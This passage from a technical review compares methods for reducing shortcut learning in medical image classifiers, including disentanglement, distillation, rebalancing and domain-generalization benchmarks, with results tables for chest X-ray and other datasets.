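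In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several versions of feature disentanglement. In one experiment, they trained networks to detect pleural effusion in CheXpert images selected so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis 95% of the time. They then tested the networks on data with no such link and on data with the link reversed. They also tried rebalancing, which repeats images of the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis during training.

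| Method | AUROC, no link | AUROC, reversed link | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 6 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 2 minutes |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 19 minutes |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 14 minutes |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 3 minutes |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52 minutes |

Distance correlation and mutual information are two choices for $D$. The best methods nearly eliminated the effect of the reversed link, but simple rebalancing scored within 0.01 of them. The gap was larger for eye scans with an artificial image pattern as the shortcut, where distance correlation with rebalancing scored 0.98 on the reversed link, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone.

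After rebalancing, a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from $z_1$ correctly 67% of the time, compared with 54% after adding distance correlation. The similar diagnostic scores suggest that the network used little of the extra information about sex that rebalancing left in $z_1$.

These methods require a label for the spurious feature in every training image, and correcting for one feature may not stop the model from using another. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell younger people from older people using brain scans, in data where both sex and the source of the scan were linked to age. On scans where both links were reversed, a network with standard training was 27.2% accurate. A method that corrected for only one feature reached 45.7%, still worse than guessing, while one that corrected for both reached 82.8%. Rebalancing the data on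 both features reached 81.9% but more than tripled the number of training examples.

Both studies selected their test images from the datasets they used for training. Their results show that the methods can remove a known shortcut, but not that the resulting models work better at another hospital.

### Learning from a specialist teacher

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Boland and colleagues trained the teacher on a small set of images without the shortcut, then trained the student on a larger set that contained it. The student learned from both the labels and the teacher by minimising

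$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \sum_l D_{\text{KL}}(p_l \,\Vert\, q_l)$$

Here $p_l$ and $q_l$ are the probabilities that small classifiers attached to layer $l$ predict for the student and the teacher. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when $p_l$ and $q_l$ are equal. Matching the layers matters because a network can pick up a simple shortcut in its early layers. For the noise shortcut in chest X-rays, the detection gap was 83 points when researchers matched only the final predictions and 38 points when they also matched intermediate layers.

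The researchers trained the student on chest X-rays from CheXpert and tested it on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The artificial shortcut appeared in every training image with a pneumothorax and in no other training images.

| Shortcut in the training images | AUROC, standard training | AUROC, student |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Square in a fixed place | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Square in a random place | 0.69 | 0.76 |

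A network trained on the same images without any shortcut scored 0.74. These results are better evidence than results from a resampled test set because the patients came from another hospital, although the shortcuts were still artificial. The comparison with standard training also favours the student, which benefited from clean images that standard training did not use. Boland and colleagues did not report the teacher's own scores or try retraining a standard network's last layer on the same clean images, so it isn't clear how much distillation itself added.

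Their teacher usually learned from 20% of the original dataset. For skin images, even 5% (56 images) substantially reduced the student's reliance on the shortcut. But the images had to be very clean. The student's performance worsened noticeably when noise or a fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's positive examples. The randomly placed square did less harm. Teachers trained on another hospital's data could also help, but they needed more of it.

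### Is specialised training better than careful standard training?

Specialised methods look best when researchers know the shortcut and build a test around it. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) tested them in a harder setting using DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets that each contain several sources. They trained models on all but one source, tested them on the one left out, and put equal effort into tuning every method. No specialised method beat standard training by more than about one percentage point on average.

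How developers choose those settings proved critical. If they choose the settings that work best on the test source, they have used information that would not be available at a new hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

Later benchmarks have mostly confirmed their caution. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested models on natural shifts, including tissue slides from new hospitals, and found that existing methods did not close the performance gap. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that they helped with some kinds of shift, such as spurious correlations, but not with others. Rockenschaub and colleagues' intensive-care results fit this pattern.

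DomainBed's tests may leave spurious links intact, as Salaudeen and colleagues argued of popular benchmarks, so its results may understate what specialised methods can do. Müller and Berens deliberately broke the spurious link and found large gains over standard training, but rebalancing achieved most of those gains too. Any new method should therefore have to beat carefully tuned standard training on balanced data.

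### Choosing a substitute

| Method | What the developer must know | Best evidence on real external data | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | A change that damages the shortcut more than the disease | In Rahman and colleagues' glaucoma study, larger colour changes raised AUROC on an unseen dataset from 0.70 to 0.75 | Leaves other shortcuts intact |
| Generated images | Which combinations are missing, with labels for them | Ktena and colleagues reported gains on outside data; FairGen's results were mixed | Copies links from its training data |
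| Group DRO | The group of every training example | No consistent gain on natural shifts in WILDS | Memorises small groups |
| Last-layer retraining | The groups in a small balanced set | The comparison above covers only photographs | Cannot recover features the network never learned |
| Disentanglement | The spurious feature of every training image | Adversarial training, a related method, did best on fairness at new hospitals in Yang and colleagues' study | The model may switch to another shortcut |
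| Distillation | Which images are free of the shortcut | AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76 at another hospital, with artificial shortcuts | The teacher may learn a shortcut too |

Several of these methods work best with a small set of real cases that break the shortcut. Such a set can be more useful than a much larger ordinary sample. For example, if one X-ray in 1,000 shows a pneumothorax without a drain, standard training gives these cases only 0.1% of the weight, however large the sample. A developer could select 100 of them from hospital archives, add suitable comparison cases, and use the set to retrain the last layer or train a teacher model.

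A small set of shortcut-breaking cases is most valuable when the developer knows which shortcut to break and the network has already learned the signs of disease. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' 64 photographs worked under those conditions. A large ordinary sample is more useful when the network has not yet learned the disease, or when nobody knows what the shortcut is. Either way, the developer should reserve some shortcut-breaking cases for testing, since an ordinary test set may contain too few to show whether the correction worked.
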